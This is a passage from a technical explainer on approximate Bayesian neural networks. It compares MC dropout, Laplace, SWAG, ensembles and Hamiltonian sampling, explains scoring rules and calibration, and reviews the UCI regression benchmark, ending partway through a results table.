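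Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, go further and call the method essentially non-Bayesian. They fitted a model with ten weights whose exact posterior is known. Dropout could produce only 1,024 functions, and it gave the true function zero probability because none of them matched it. Drawing more dropout samples cannot add new functions to this set, whereas samples from the exact posterior cover it more fully as their number grows. The zero probability is a weak objection on its own, since any finite set of posterior samples would almost certainly miss the true function too.

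Their point about the shape of the distribution is more serious. MC dropout always produces many separate peaks, at the trained weights and at copies of them with some entries set to zero, even if the true posterior has a single peak. The user also sets the dropout rate, often to get the best accuracy, and the data do not update it. So the spread partly reflects a design choice, as the constant 0.18 in the house example does. The spread may still be useful as a warning, but the theory behind MC dropout gives little reason to expect it to have the right width on unfamiliar inputs.

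### Laplace and SWAG

The Laplace approximation centres its Gaussian on the weights of a finished MAP network, ŵ. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output at input x, a list of 751 slopes that describe how the output responds to a small change in each weight. The covariance of the Gaussian is usually

Σ = [(1/σ²) Σ_n g(x_n) g(x_n)ᵀ + diag(1/s_i²)]⁻¹

where σ² is the noise variance, s_i² is the prior variance of weight i and the inner sum runs over the training points. The variance is small in directions that change the training outputs and close to the prior variance in directions that do not.

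One can predict by drawing weights from this Gaussian and running the network, which is called sampled Laplace. Linearised Laplace instead replaces the network by a straight-line approximation around ŵ,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; ŵ) + g(x)ᵀ(w − ŵ)

A linear function of Gaussian weights is Gaussian, so the predictive distribution needs no sampling. Its mean is the MAP network's output and its variance is

σ² + g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x)

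The two-weight house model is already linear, so Laplace gives the exact 0.095 and 2.

Linearising adds a second approximation to the Gaussian, yet it improves the predictions. Foong and colleagues left sampled Laplace out of a plot because it fit the data so badly that its error bars filled the figure. A network with two weights in sequence shows why. Its output is w₁w₂, the prior and noise variances are again 1, and ten observations average 1.1. The MAP weights are w₁ = w₂ = 1. Near this point, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same small amount t hardly changes the output, so the Gaussian is wide in that direction, and t has a standard deviation of 0.7. But the network's actual output is (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², which falls to 0 at t = 1. Averaged over samples, the prediction is about 0.52, far below the data. In the linearised model the two changes cancel for every t, so the mean prediction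 stays at 1. The covariance is calculated from the slopes at ŵ, so it suits the linearised model but not the original network.

For the 751-weight network, Σ has 282,376 distinct entries. Computing it requires one gradient per training point and the inversion of a 751 × 751 matrix, which takes well under a second on a laptop. The computation needed for inversion grows with the cube of the number of weights, so large networks need a simpler form of Σ, such as one for the last layer only. Linearised Laplace keeps the correlations between weights but ignores all other peaks of the posterior and any skew in the one it describes. It also depends on the network being smooth near ŵ. Foong and colleagues used smooth tanh units for it because ReLUs caused problems.

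Kurle and colleagues also rely on local linearity. Their method, BALI, treats each layer as a separate Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact solution. The targets for a hidden layer are its current outputs, shifted in the direction given by backpropagation. BALI represents the covariance within each layer as a product of two small matrices, which takes about 2,700 numbers in total across the layers of the 751-weight network. This keeps some of the correlation within layers but none between them.

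SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging Gaussian, gets its covariance from the training run. After ordinary training, the network is trained further at a fairly high learning rate, and a Gaussian is fitted to weights saved at intervals. Predictions are made by sampling from this Gaussian. The usual version stores a mean, a variance for each weight and the last 20 or so deviations from the mean, which capture some of the correlations between weights. This takes about 16,500 numbers for the 751-weight network. The width of the Gaussian depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as on the posterior. Farquhar found that versions with and without the extra deviations performed similarly on small photographs, which fits his view that correlations matter less in deep networks.

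### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starts. Each member m predicts a mean μ_m and a noise variance σ_m². The ensemble's prediction is the equal mixture of these Gaussians, with

mean μ = (1/M) Σ_m μ_m

variance = (1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ)²

Storage, training and prediction all cost five times as much as for one network, though the five training runs can proceed in parallel.

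In the house example, the ensemble's spread depends on whether training penalises large weights. Suppose first that training minimises only the squared error and that the starting weights have a variance of 1. Each step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so the members end up with the same w₁ + w₂ but keep their random starting values of w₁ − w₂. With many members, the epistemic variance is 0 for the familiar house and 2 for the unfamiliar one, close to the exact answer. If training also penalises large weights, as a Gaussian prior would require, w₁ − w₂ shrinks to zero in every member. All members then reach the same MAP solution, and the variance is 0 for both houses. A nonlinear network has many separate solutions, so its members can still differ under the penalty, but their spread isn't guaranteed to match the posterior's.

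The main reason for not counting ensembles as Bayesian is that adding members brings the mixture closer to the distribution of training results, which need not be the posterior. The mixture also gives members equal weight, whatever the posterior probability around them, and leaves out the posterior's spread around each one. The argument for counting them is that a BNN's prediction averages over different functions that fit the data. Five networks in separate modes may approximate this average better than a thousand samples around one mode, which may all compute nearly the same function.

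How much each omission matters depends on the network. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) compared single networks, ensembles, posterior samples around one network, and samples around every member of an ensemble. For a network with 7,452 weights that classified pictures of clothing, the average log probability of the correct label (higher is better) was −0.725 for a single network, −0.684 with sampling around one network, −0.486 for an ensemble and −0.430 for the combination. For a network with 61,706 weights, the single network scored −0.361, and sampling around one network (−0.225) helped about as much as an ensemble (−0.227). The combination was again best, at −0.216. By Farquhar's criterion, such comparisons are a better guide than whether ensembles count as Bayesian.

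### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) fits no Gaussian. It produces a long series of weight settings whose distribution approaches the posterior, and it predicts by averaging over them. It treats the weights as the position of a particle with momentum r and total energy

H(w, r) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w) + ½ Σ r_i²

HMC does not need the unknown p(D), because it only adds a constant to the energy. To produce one sample, HMC draws a random momentum and simulates the particle's motion in many small steps. Each step updates the momentum using the gradient of the log posterior and updates the weights using the momentum. Exact motion would conserve the energy, but finite steps introduce an error ΔH. HMC accepts the new position with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)) and otherwise repeats the old one. This correction keeps the step errors from changing the long-run distribution of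 the samples.

Each HMC step, however, needs a gradient over the entire dataset. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that chooses the number of steps automatically, takes up to 1,024 such gradients per sample at its default setting. It also needs shorter steps as the number of weights grows, because accumulated errors would otherwise make it reject nearly every move.

HMC captures the posterior's correlations, skew and, in principle, all its modes. In practice a chain is finite and may never leave the region where it started. Missing a mode does no harm if it gives the same predictions as one the chain has visited, but a chain can also miss modes that correspond to different functions. So even with HMC as the reference, nobody can verify that a run has reached the exact posterior.

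### Cheaper sampling

Recent work has made sampling much cheaper for small networks. Sommer and colleagues' 2025 method first trains an ordinary deep ensemble, so that each chain starts at weights that already fit. It then runs a sampler called microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo from every member. The sampler moves the weights at constant speed in a direction u, with

dw = u dt

du = (1 − uuᵀ)(∇log p(w|D)/(d − 1) dt + η dW)

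where d is the number of weights. The factor (1 − uuᵀ) removes any push along u, so the gradient can only turn the direction of travel. The term η dW adds random turns, which help the chain reach new regions.

The sampler omits HMC's acceptance test, so it can take longer steps in networks with many weights. Omitting the test introduces some bias into the samples, which the method keeps small by adjusting the step size according to the energy error. Each chain takes 50,000 steps to settle and tune itself, then 10,000 to collect samples. At two gradients per step, each chain computes 120,000 gradients, whereas NUTS used about 1.1 million per chain in the same comparison.

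Sommer and colleagues timed both samplers on six regression datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. On the largest dataset, a set of protein measurements, sampling took 19.5 minutes, compared with 153 for NUTS. On the smallest, 308 records about yachts, it took slightly longer than NUTS, 0.64 minutes compared with 0.58. They put the total time at roughly twice that of the ensemble alone, but their figures range from two to five times.

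Every gradient in this method still uses the full dataset. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) use small random batches instead. They prove that the gradient noise from these batches leaves the long-run distribution correct only if it is equally strong in all directions. In neural networks it usually isn't, so they rescale each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise. They also reject any step with an unusually large energy error, because large networks otherwise became unstable.

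The rescaled version came close to full-data sampling on three regression datasets when both made the same number of passes through the data. On one of the three, a set of building energy records, the average log density of test outcomes was still 0.19 nats higher with full-data sampling, although Sommer and colleagues describe the gap as closed. They also ran the method on an image classifier with 22 million weights. The rescaling is approximate, and they acknowledge that some bias remains. The method's samples are therefore less suitable than HMC's as a reference for the true posterior, even where they predict well.

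Software libraries now include most of the other methods. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a library with variational layers, SWAG, Laplace, MC dropout and deep ensembles. Users can also combine methods, for example by fitting a Laplace approximation around each member of an ensemble, which adds the width that a plain ensemble lacks. The library lists ensembles separately from Bayesian networks, and lists MC dropout and Laplace under methods applied after training. The paper's comparison of six such libraries has no entry for PBP or full-data HMC.

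The figures in the table below are for the 751-weight network and exclude the noise variance. They are based on five ensemble members, 20 stored deviations for SWAG, 1,000 samples for HMC, and ten microcanonical chains with 100 samples each.

| Method | Numbers stored | Training cost | Cost of one prediction | Keeps weight correlations? | Covers several modes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 751 | One run | One pass | No | No |
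| MFVI | 1,502 | One run, often slower to converge | One pass per sample | No | No |
| PBP | 1,502 | One run, preferably with few passes through the data | One pass with means and variances | No | No |
| MC dropout | 751 | One run | T passes | Only those due to dropping whole units | No; its peaks all derive from one set of weights |
| Linearised Laplace | 283,127 | One run, one gradient per data point and a matrix inversion | One pass, one gradient and a matrix product | Yes | No |
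| SWAG | About 16,500 | One run plus extra passes through the data | One pass per sample | Partly | No |
| Deep ensemble | 3,755 | Five runs | Five passes | No width around any member | Yes, up to five |
| HMC (NUTS) | 751,000 | Up to 1,024 full-data gradients per sample | 1,000 passes | Yes | In principle, though a chain may miss some |
| Microcanonical ensemble | 751,000 | Ten runs, then 120,000 full-data gradients per chain | 1,000 passes | Yes | Yes, up to ten starting points |

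## Scoring a predictive distribution

Researchers compare these methods by holding back some data, having each trained model predict the held-out outcomes, and scoring the predictions with a single number. For example, a held-out house has only one sale price, which isn't enough to determine how wide the predictive distribution for that house should have been. Researchers can only assess the widths indirectly, from many outcomes at once, and each of the common scores can be misleading.

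### Squared error and log-likelihood

For mean predictions μ_n and N held-out outcomes y_n, the root-mean-square error (RMSE) is

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ_n (y_n − μ_n)²]

RMSE uses only the mean of each predictive distribution, so a BNN and an ordinary network with the same means have the same RMSE, even if their predictive intervals differ greatly.

The test log-likelihood is the average log probability density that the predictive distribution gives to the held-out outcomes. Its negative is the NLL, so lower is better. For one outcome and a Gaussian prediction,

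NLL = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

The first term grows with the width of the prediction, and the second grows with the error relative to that width. If σ = 1 and the mean is off by 3, the terms are 0.92 and 4.5, for a total of 5.42 nats. With the same error and σ = 3, they are 2.02 and 0.5, for a total of 2.52. If the mean had been exactly right, the wider prediction would have scored worse, with 2.02 nats compared to 0.92.

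Because the error is squared, a single confident mistake can dominate the average loss. An error of 30 with σ = 1 gives a loss of about 451 nats. Suppose a narrow model with σ = 1 and a wide model with σ = 3 predict the same means for 100 test houses. On 99 of the houses, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, which matches the narrow model's σ, so it averages 1.42 nats against the wide model's 2.07. On the last house, both models are off by 30. Over all 100 houses, the narrow model then averages 5.91 nats and the wide one 2.57.

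A better log-likelihood can also come entirely from better means. If σ is the same for every input, its best value on the test set is the RMSE, and the average NLL is then 1.42 + ln(RMSE). Reducing the RMSE by 10% lowers the average NLL by about 0.11 nats, even though σ is still the same for every input.

With posterior samples, one can compute the score from the mixture of Gaussians itself or from a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance. In the earlier example, with predictions of 2, 4 and 6 and a noise variance of 1, an outcome of 12 has a log density of −20.0 under the mixture and −10.3 under the single Gaussian. The gap is large only for outcomes far from every sampled prediction, which matter most on unfamiliar inputs.

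### Proper scoring rules

A score is proper if a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by reporting a distribution other than the one she believes, and strictly proper if every other report makes her expected score worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the theory. Log-likelihood is strictly proper. For instance, if the errors have standard deviation s, a Gaussian forecast with the right mean has the lowest expected negative log-likelihood (NLL) when its standard deviation is also s. Squared error is proper but not strictly so, because every forecast with the right mean has the same expected squared error.

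Some scores that look sensible aren't proper. One is the squared error plus the predicted variance, which seems to penalise both inaccuracy and vagueness. A forecaster who believes the variance is 1 expects a penalty of 2 if she reports it honestly and 1 if she reports a variance of zero. Another improper score is the density itself, without the logarithm. If she believes in a standard normal distribution, she expects a score of 0.28 for reporting it. She can raise that to 0.38 by reporting a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5, although she thinks the outcome has a 62% chance of falling outside that range.

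Proper scores give the true distribution the best average score in the long run, but approximate posteriors rarely produce the true distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. They see no way to avoid this and recommend choosing a score that suits the application.

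The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a common alternative to log-likelihood. For a predictive distribution with cumulative distribution function F,

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the outcome is at or below t and 0 otherwise. It also equals

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the prediction, so it is easy to estimate from samples. CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, lower is better, and it reduces to the absolute error if the prediction is a single number.

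A miss of 3 gives a CRPS of 2.44 with σ = 1 and 1.81 with σ = 3, so the wider prediction again scores better. But a miss of 30 gives only 29.4 and 28.3, because CRPS grows in proportion to a large miss, not to its square. On the 100 houses above, the narrow model now scores better, with an average of 0.85 against 1.11. CRPS is also more stable than NLL in small samples, as Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*. In exchange, it barely distinguishes a large miss made with high confidence from one made with less. If the last house represents the cases a warning should catch, log-likelihood suits a safety evaluation better.

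Log-likelihood can give high scores to uninformative predictions when outcomes take only a few values. Suppose the outcome is a whole-number rating from 1 to 10, and a model puts a tenth of its probability in a spike of width 0.001 around each number. Every outcome then has a density of 100 and a log-likelihood of 4.6 nats, although the prediction uses no information about the item rated. Narrower spikes raise the score without limit. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 competition on predictive uncertainty. CRPS avoids this problem because it uses cumulative probabilities.

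### The units of the target

Before training, researchers usually normalise the target by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation s. Undoing this stretches the predictive distribution by a factor of s and divides its density by s, so

log p(y) = log p(z) − log s

where z is the normalised outcome. Suppose a model predicts normalised outcomes with a correct noise standard deviation of 0.3. Its expected log-likelihood is −0.22. In the original units this becomes −4.82 if the target has a standard deviation of 100, and +4.39 if it has a standard deviation of 0.01. The positive score doesn't indicate a better model. In the same way, stating prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars lowers the log-likelihood by ln 1000, or 6.91 nats, and changes no prediction.

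Multiplying the targets by s subtracts log s from both methods' log-likelihoods, so the difference between them on the same dataset doesn't depend on the units. The same rescaling multiplies RMSE and CRPS, and the differences between methods, by s. A plain average of either metric over datasets therefore mostly reflects the dataset with the largest numbers.

Normalised scores are still hard to compare across datasets. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of cases depend on both the quality of the forecasts and how predictable the outcomes are. Weather forecasters therefore use skill scores, which rescale the result to 0 for a reference forecast and 1 for a perfect one. Skill scores are generally improper, even if the underlying score is proper.

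### Coverage, width and the calibration curve

Coverage, the fraction of outcomes inside their predicted intervals, is easy to understand but is a limited measure on its own, because intervals can have the right coverage while ignoring the input. For example, the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all past home prices covers about 90% of new prices from the same market, even though it is the same for a studio flat and a villa.

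A model can predict every mean correctly and still give uncertainty estimates that are useless for telling which inputs are riskier. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half of all houses and 5 for the other half. A model that gives every house the interval μ ± 6.41 covers nearly all outcomes in the quiet half and 80% in the noisy half, so its overall coverage is 90%. If its full distribution is also calibrated on average, it gives every house a 28% chance of an error larger than 3, while the actual chances are 0.3% in the quiet half and 55% in the noisy half. A system that refers houses when the predicted chance exceeds 5% would refer all of them, and one with a 30% threshold would refer none.

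Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making predictions as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated. In the example, the correct intervals of ±1.64 and ±8.22 also cover 90% of outcomes, and their mean width is 9.9, compared with 12.8 for the constant intervals. Mean width is informative only alongside coverage, since intervals of zero width are the sharpest possible. Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score that combines the two. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which an outcome falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better, and the correct intervals average 12.4, compared with 17.6 for the constant ones.

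Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, check many levels at once. For each probability p_j they count the fraction p̂_j of outcomes at or below the predicted p_j quantile, and plot p̂_j against p_j. A calibrated model gives a diagonal line. If a model has the right means but a σ half as large as it should be, 26% of outcomes fall below its 10% quantile and 74% below its 90% quantile. Kuleshov and colleagues summarise the curve by

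calibration error = Σ_j w_j (p_j − p̂_j)²

with all weights w_j equal to 1 in their experiments. For the levels 10%, 50% and 90%, the overconfident model has an error of 0.052. Since this is a sum, adding levels makes it larger, and errors computed with different numbers of levels aren't comparable. The curve also averages over all inputs, so the constant-width model can follow the diagonal perfectly.

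### Scores for classifiers

For a classifier, the NLL is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. With two classes, the Brier score is (1 − p)². Both scores are strictly proper. If p is 0.1%, the NLL is 6.9 and the Brier score is 0.998. As p approaches zero, the NLL grows without limit, while the Brier score never exceeds 1.

The two scores also weight decisions differently. Gneiting and Raftery present Mark Schervish's result that a proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of losses from decisions with different thresholds. In the deferral rule, the threshold is c/L. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while NLL gives a threshold q the weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 21 at 5% and 4 at 50%. NLL is therefore more relevant if errors are much worse than referrals, because c/L is then small.

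Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. ECE isn't a proper score. If 70% of images show cats, a classifier that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. Another classifier that is right 95% of the time but always claims 90% has an ECE of 0.05. The second is far more useful, and the proper scores agree, with a Brier score of 0.05 against 0.21 and an NLL of 0.22 against 0.61. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If half the predictions in a bin have 91% confidence and are always right, and the other half have 99% confidence and are right 91% of the time, the bin's average confidence is 95% and its accuracy 95.5%, so it contributes almost nothing.

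### Log-likelihood and the posterior

Test log-likelihood measures how well predictions match outcomes, not how closely an approximation matches the exact posterior, though papers on approximate inference often treat a higher score as evidence of a better approximation. The expected score equals −KL(true distribution‖predictive distribution) plus a constant, so an approximation can score better than the exact posterior if its errors happen to move the predictions closer to the true distribution.

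A model with one unknown shows this. Let the outcome be θ plus noise of variance 1, with a standard normal prior on θ, and let the only training observation be 0. The exact posterior has mean 0 and variance ½, so the predictive variance is 1.5. An approximation that sets θ to 0 predicts with variance 1. If the true θ is 0, the expected log-likelihood is −1.42 for the approximation and −1.46 for the exact posterior. If the true θ is 1, it is −1.92 for the approximation and −1.79 for the exact posterior. The exact posterior does better when the scores are averaged over the posterior for θ, but a benchmark dataset has only one true function, so the approximation can score higher on it.

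Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, give several examples from linear regression, where the exact posterior is known. In one, they fitted a straight line to 500 points from a curve and approximated the posterior with SWAG at several learning rates. The exact 95% interval for the slope was −1.96 to −1.79. The learning rate with the best test log-likelihood gave −4.46 to 0.74, which was the worst approximation of those tried and left the sign of the slope in doubt. It scored best because the straight line could not follow the curve, and the extra width covered the resulting errors.

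Deshpande and colleagues found that an approximation can score higher than the exact posterior even when the model is correctly specified. With ten data points, some approximations wider than the exact posterior did so by more than the sampling error. This advantage should disappear with enough data if the model is correct, but they stress that practically every real model is misspecified.

Log-likelihood and RMSE can also rank models differently. Deshpande and colleagues fitted two models to 100,000 points whose noise followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The model that had the right form for the mean but assumed Gaussian noise had an RMSE of 1.000 and a log-likelihood of −1.420. The model with Laplace noise but the wrong intercept had a worse RMSE, 1.025, but a better log-likelihood, −1.389. They argue that log-likelihood is a reasonable score if the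 aim is prediction, but not if the aim is to recover the posterior.

*Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) compared ten methods with HMC. Its regression networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, a fixed prior and the true noise variance. In the first problem, the outcomes were 0.1x³ plus noise, and the 80 training inputs left a gap between −1 and 1. PBP gave the same mean as HMC but a much smaller spread in the gap. On test inputs spread evenly from −4 to 4, PBP's log-likelihood was −0.25 and HMC's was −0.42. The cubic is nearly flat in the gap, so PBP's narrow predictions happened to be right, while HMC scored lower because it allowed for functions that bend there.

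The second problem used a wavier function, −(1 + x) sin(1.2x), with 80 training inputs outside the range −2 to 2 and two inside it. The model's prior uncertainty suited this function. The table shows some of the results, including those for stochastic gradient HMC, a version of HMC that needs less computation because it computes gradients on small batches.

| Method | RMSE | Test log-likelihood | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean width |
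|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | 1.18 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.90 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| MC dropout | 1.45 | −5.99 | 60% | 1.64 |
| MFVI | 2.33 | −41.12 | 46% | 1.67 |
| PBP | 2.92 | −106.78 | 32% | 0.81 |

PBP went from scoring 0.17 nats above HMC to scoring 105 below it, although its spread was too small in both problems. The scores now roughly follow the quality of the approximation, but MC dropout has a higher log-likelihood than the ensemble despite a much larger RMSE and lower coverage. Yao and colleagues conclude that these scores mix the quality of the inference with how well the model suits the data. Their datasets have one input and about 80 training points, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to larger problems, but the scores mix model and inference at any size.

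### Coverage over many training sets

Ordinary coverage uses only one training set. Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, generated 500 training sets for each of four synthetic problems so that they could measure two stricter quantities, marginal and conditional coverage. Marginal coverage averages over both training sets and test points. Conditional coverage fixes one test input and averages only over training sets, so it can show that the intervals fail at a particular unfamiliar input. They compared 14 algorithms, with HMC as the reference, and varied settings such as the learning rate.

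In the problem without unfamiliar test inputs, the most accurate settings often had poor intervals. At its most accurate setting, SWAG explained 99% of the variance in the outcomes, but its 95% intervals had a marginal coverage of 3%, and no setting raised this above 20%. Deep ensembles reached 95% coverage at one setting while explaining 99% of the variance, but their coverage was only 88% at the setting chosen for accuracy. MC dropout's coverage was between 83% and 85% even at its best settings, and the Laplace approximation's intervals were too wide, with 99% coverage. Tuning a method for RMSE can therefore give it poor intervals, and differences between methods compared at a single setting may be due more to the setting than to the methods.

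Coverage measured with only one training set could also be misleading. For stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a mini-batch sampler, ordinary coverage varied widely between training sets and was sometimes close to 95%, while marginal and conditional coverage were far below 95%. Researchers can't draw 500 fresh training sets outside simulations, so Staber and Da Veiga suggest resampling the one available.

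Staber and Da Veiga then moved some test inputs outside the training distribution. This made 95% coverage harder to reach with most methods, including deep ensembles, even where their mean predictions remained accurate. They attribute this to intervals that were too narrow on the new inputs.

A method's distance to the posterior did not reliably indicate its coverage. SWAG had very low coverage but was among the closest methods by the kernelised Stein discrepancy, which compares samples with the posterior using only the gradient of the posterior's log density. Distance to HMC in function space tracked coverage and accuracy better than distance in weight space, which fits Rügamer's point that different weights can compute the same function.

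### Recalibration on held-out data

If intervals are too narrow on held-out data, one can correct them without retraining the model. For every point in a separate calibration set, Kuleshov and colleagues compute F_n(y_n), the predicted probability of an outcome at or below the actual one. They then fit an increasing function R that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies, and use R(F(y)) as the corrected forecast. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the predicted 95% quantile, the corrected forecast treats it as the 80% quantile.

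They tested this correction on eight UCI datasets, holding out a random quarter of each for testing. For an approximate BNN, the calibration error fell on all eight, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on car data and from 0.096 to 0.028 on wine data. For Bayesian linear regression, it fell on six and rose slightly on two. The corrected BNN also had a lower calibration error than a deep ensemble on every dataset, but the ensemble was not corrected, so this is weak evidence about which is the better starting point. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) compares a later method with theirs. It also checks how much the correction worsens an ordinary training loss, because a model can become calibrated by making vaguer predictions.

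The method's guarantee requires enough calibration data drawn independently from the same distribution as the later cases. R depends only on the predicted probability, so it applies the same correction to every input. Suppose a model predicts σ = 1 on all inputs, while its errors have a standard deviation of 2 on familiar inputs and 8 on unfamiliar ones. Recalibrating on familiar data doubles the width of the model's 90% intervals. Their coverage rises to 90% on familiar inputs, but only from 16% to 32% on unfamiliar ones.

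Recalibration can also damage intervals that were right. Suppose another model predicts σ = 2 on familiar inputs, where the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and σ = 8 on unfamiliar inputs, where 8 is correct. The model's intervals are too wide on the calibration set, which contains only familiar inputs, so R halves every width. Coverage on familiar inputs is now exactly 90%, but on unfamiliar inputs it falls from 90% to 59%. Testing only on familiar inputs would miss this drop and show only the improvement.

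## The UCI regression benchmark

Papers that propose a new approximation usually compare it with older ones on about ten small regression datasets. Hernández-Lobato and Adams chose the datasets and the procedure in 2015 to test PBP. The benchmark is named after the University of California, Irvine (UCI), which runs an online repository of public datasets.

### The 2015 protocol

For each dataset, the procedure is:

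1. Put a random 90% of the rows in the training set and the other 10% in the test set.
2. Subtract the training mean from each input feature and from the target, and divide by the training standard deviation.
3. Train a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs (100 for the Protein and Year datasets). Make 40 passes through the training rows and update the weights after every row.
4. Convert the predictions back to the target's original units, and compute RMSE and the average log-likelihood on the test rows.
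5. Repeat with new random splits, 20 in all (five for Protein, one for Year), and report the mean of each score with its standard error.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores across splits, divided by the square root of the number of splits (4.47 for 20 splits).

PBP learns its noise variance and prior variance from the training data. Ordinary backpropagation and the variational baseline also need a learning rate and a momentum, and backpropagation needs a penalty on large weights. For each split, Hernández-Lobato and Adams set aside a fifth of the training rows, tested 30 combinations of settings on them, then retrained on the whole training set with the best combination.

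| Dataset | Rows | Features | Target | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 6 | Water resistance of a hull | Towing experiments in Delft |
| Boston housing | 506 | 13 | Median home value in a census tract | Census and other public records |
| Energy | 768 | 8 | Heating load of a building | Simulation |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 8 | Compressive strength | Laboratory tests |
| Wine (red) | 1,599 | 11 | Taste rating, in whole numbers | Chemical tests and tasters |
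| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 8 | Distance of a robot arm's tip from a target | Simulation |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 4 | Hourly electricity output | Sensors at one plant |
| Naval | 11,934 | 16 | Wear of a ship's turbine compressor | Simulation |
| Protein | 45,730 | 9 | Error of a predicted protein structure | Computer-generated structures |
| Year | 515,345 | 90 | Release year of a song | Features of audio recordings |

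Three of the ten datasets (energy, kin8nm and naval) come from simulators, although Hernández-Lobato and Adams describe all ten as real-world. Kin8nm comes from a University of Toronto collection, and the Boston data circulated through an archive at Carnegie Mellon University. Harrison and Rubinfeld, who published the Boston data in 1978, computed one of its 13 features from the share of Black residents in each tract. The software library scikit-learn removed the dataset in 2022 because of this feature and the assumptions about segregation behind it.

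Some of the datasets are complete grids. The naval simulation covers every combination of 51 compressor states, 26 turbine states and 9 speeds. When a random tenth of the rows goes into the test set, a test row that isn't at either end of the compressor range has a 99% chance of matching a training row in everything but one step of compressor state. The yacht data cover 22 hulls at 14 speeds each, so the training set contains an average of 12.6 speeds per hull. A random split therefore almost never tests a network on an unfamiliar hull. Researchers later introduced gap splits, which hold out all the rows within one range of a feature's values.

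### The first results

PBP had the lowest RMSE on six of the ten datasets. On the yacht dataset, its RMSE was 1.015, compared with 1.182 for ordinary backpropagation and 6.887 for the variational baseline, a 2011 version of MFVI. Hernández-Lobato and Adams attribute the baseline's poor results to noise from randomly sampling both weights and data. The 6.887 is weak evidence about MFVI in general, since Farquhar later reached 1.75 on yacht with his own implementation.

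Ordinary backpropagation was the most accurate on the other four datasets, including all three simulated ones. On the energy dataset, its RMSE was 1.098, compared with 1.804 for PBP.

PBP also had a better log-likelihood than the variational baseline on eight datasets, and the two were nearly equal on kin8nm and naval. Hernández-Lobato and Adams didn't report log-likelihoods for ordinary backpropagation, so their results don't show whether PBP's spread is better than a fixed noise variance.

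The formula for constant widths, NLL = 1.42 + ln(RMSE), gives a rough answer. On protein, PBP's RMSE of 4.732 would give an NLL of 2.97 if every prediction had the same, best-chosen width, and PBP's actual NLL was also 2.97. The two figures also agree to two decimals on power plant (2.84) and Year (3.60). On yacht, PBP's NLL was 1.63, worse than the 1.43 that a constant width would give. PBP did not clearly beat the constant width on any dataset. The comparison slightly favours the constant width, because the formula uses the best width for the test set, which nobody knows in advance.

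An experiment by Gal and Ghahramani supports this reading. On Boston housing, they trained a network with the dropout probability set to zero, which makes it an ordinary network with a tuned noise variance. Its log-likelihood was −2.59, compared with −2.57 (standard error 0.09) for PBP. So a method can get a competitive log-likelihood on random splits without widening its predictions on any input.

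### MC dropout and deep ensembles

Gal and Ghahramani tested MC dropout with the same datasets and network sizes. They used low dropout probabilities, 0.05 and 0.005, because the networks were small, and chose the noise precision τ by its log-likelihood on validation data. MC dropout had a better log-likelihood than PBP on all ten datasets. It also had a lower RMSE on most of them, but not on yacht. Part of this lead may come from training for ten times as many passes.

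In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell added an ensemble of five networks, each trained for 40 passes to predict both a mean and a noise variance. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones. Lower is better for both scores.

| Dataset | RMSE: PBP | RMSE: MC dropout | RMSE: ensemble | NLL: PBP | NLL: MC dropout | NLL: ensemble |
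|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.18 |
| Boston housing | 3.01 | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.41 |
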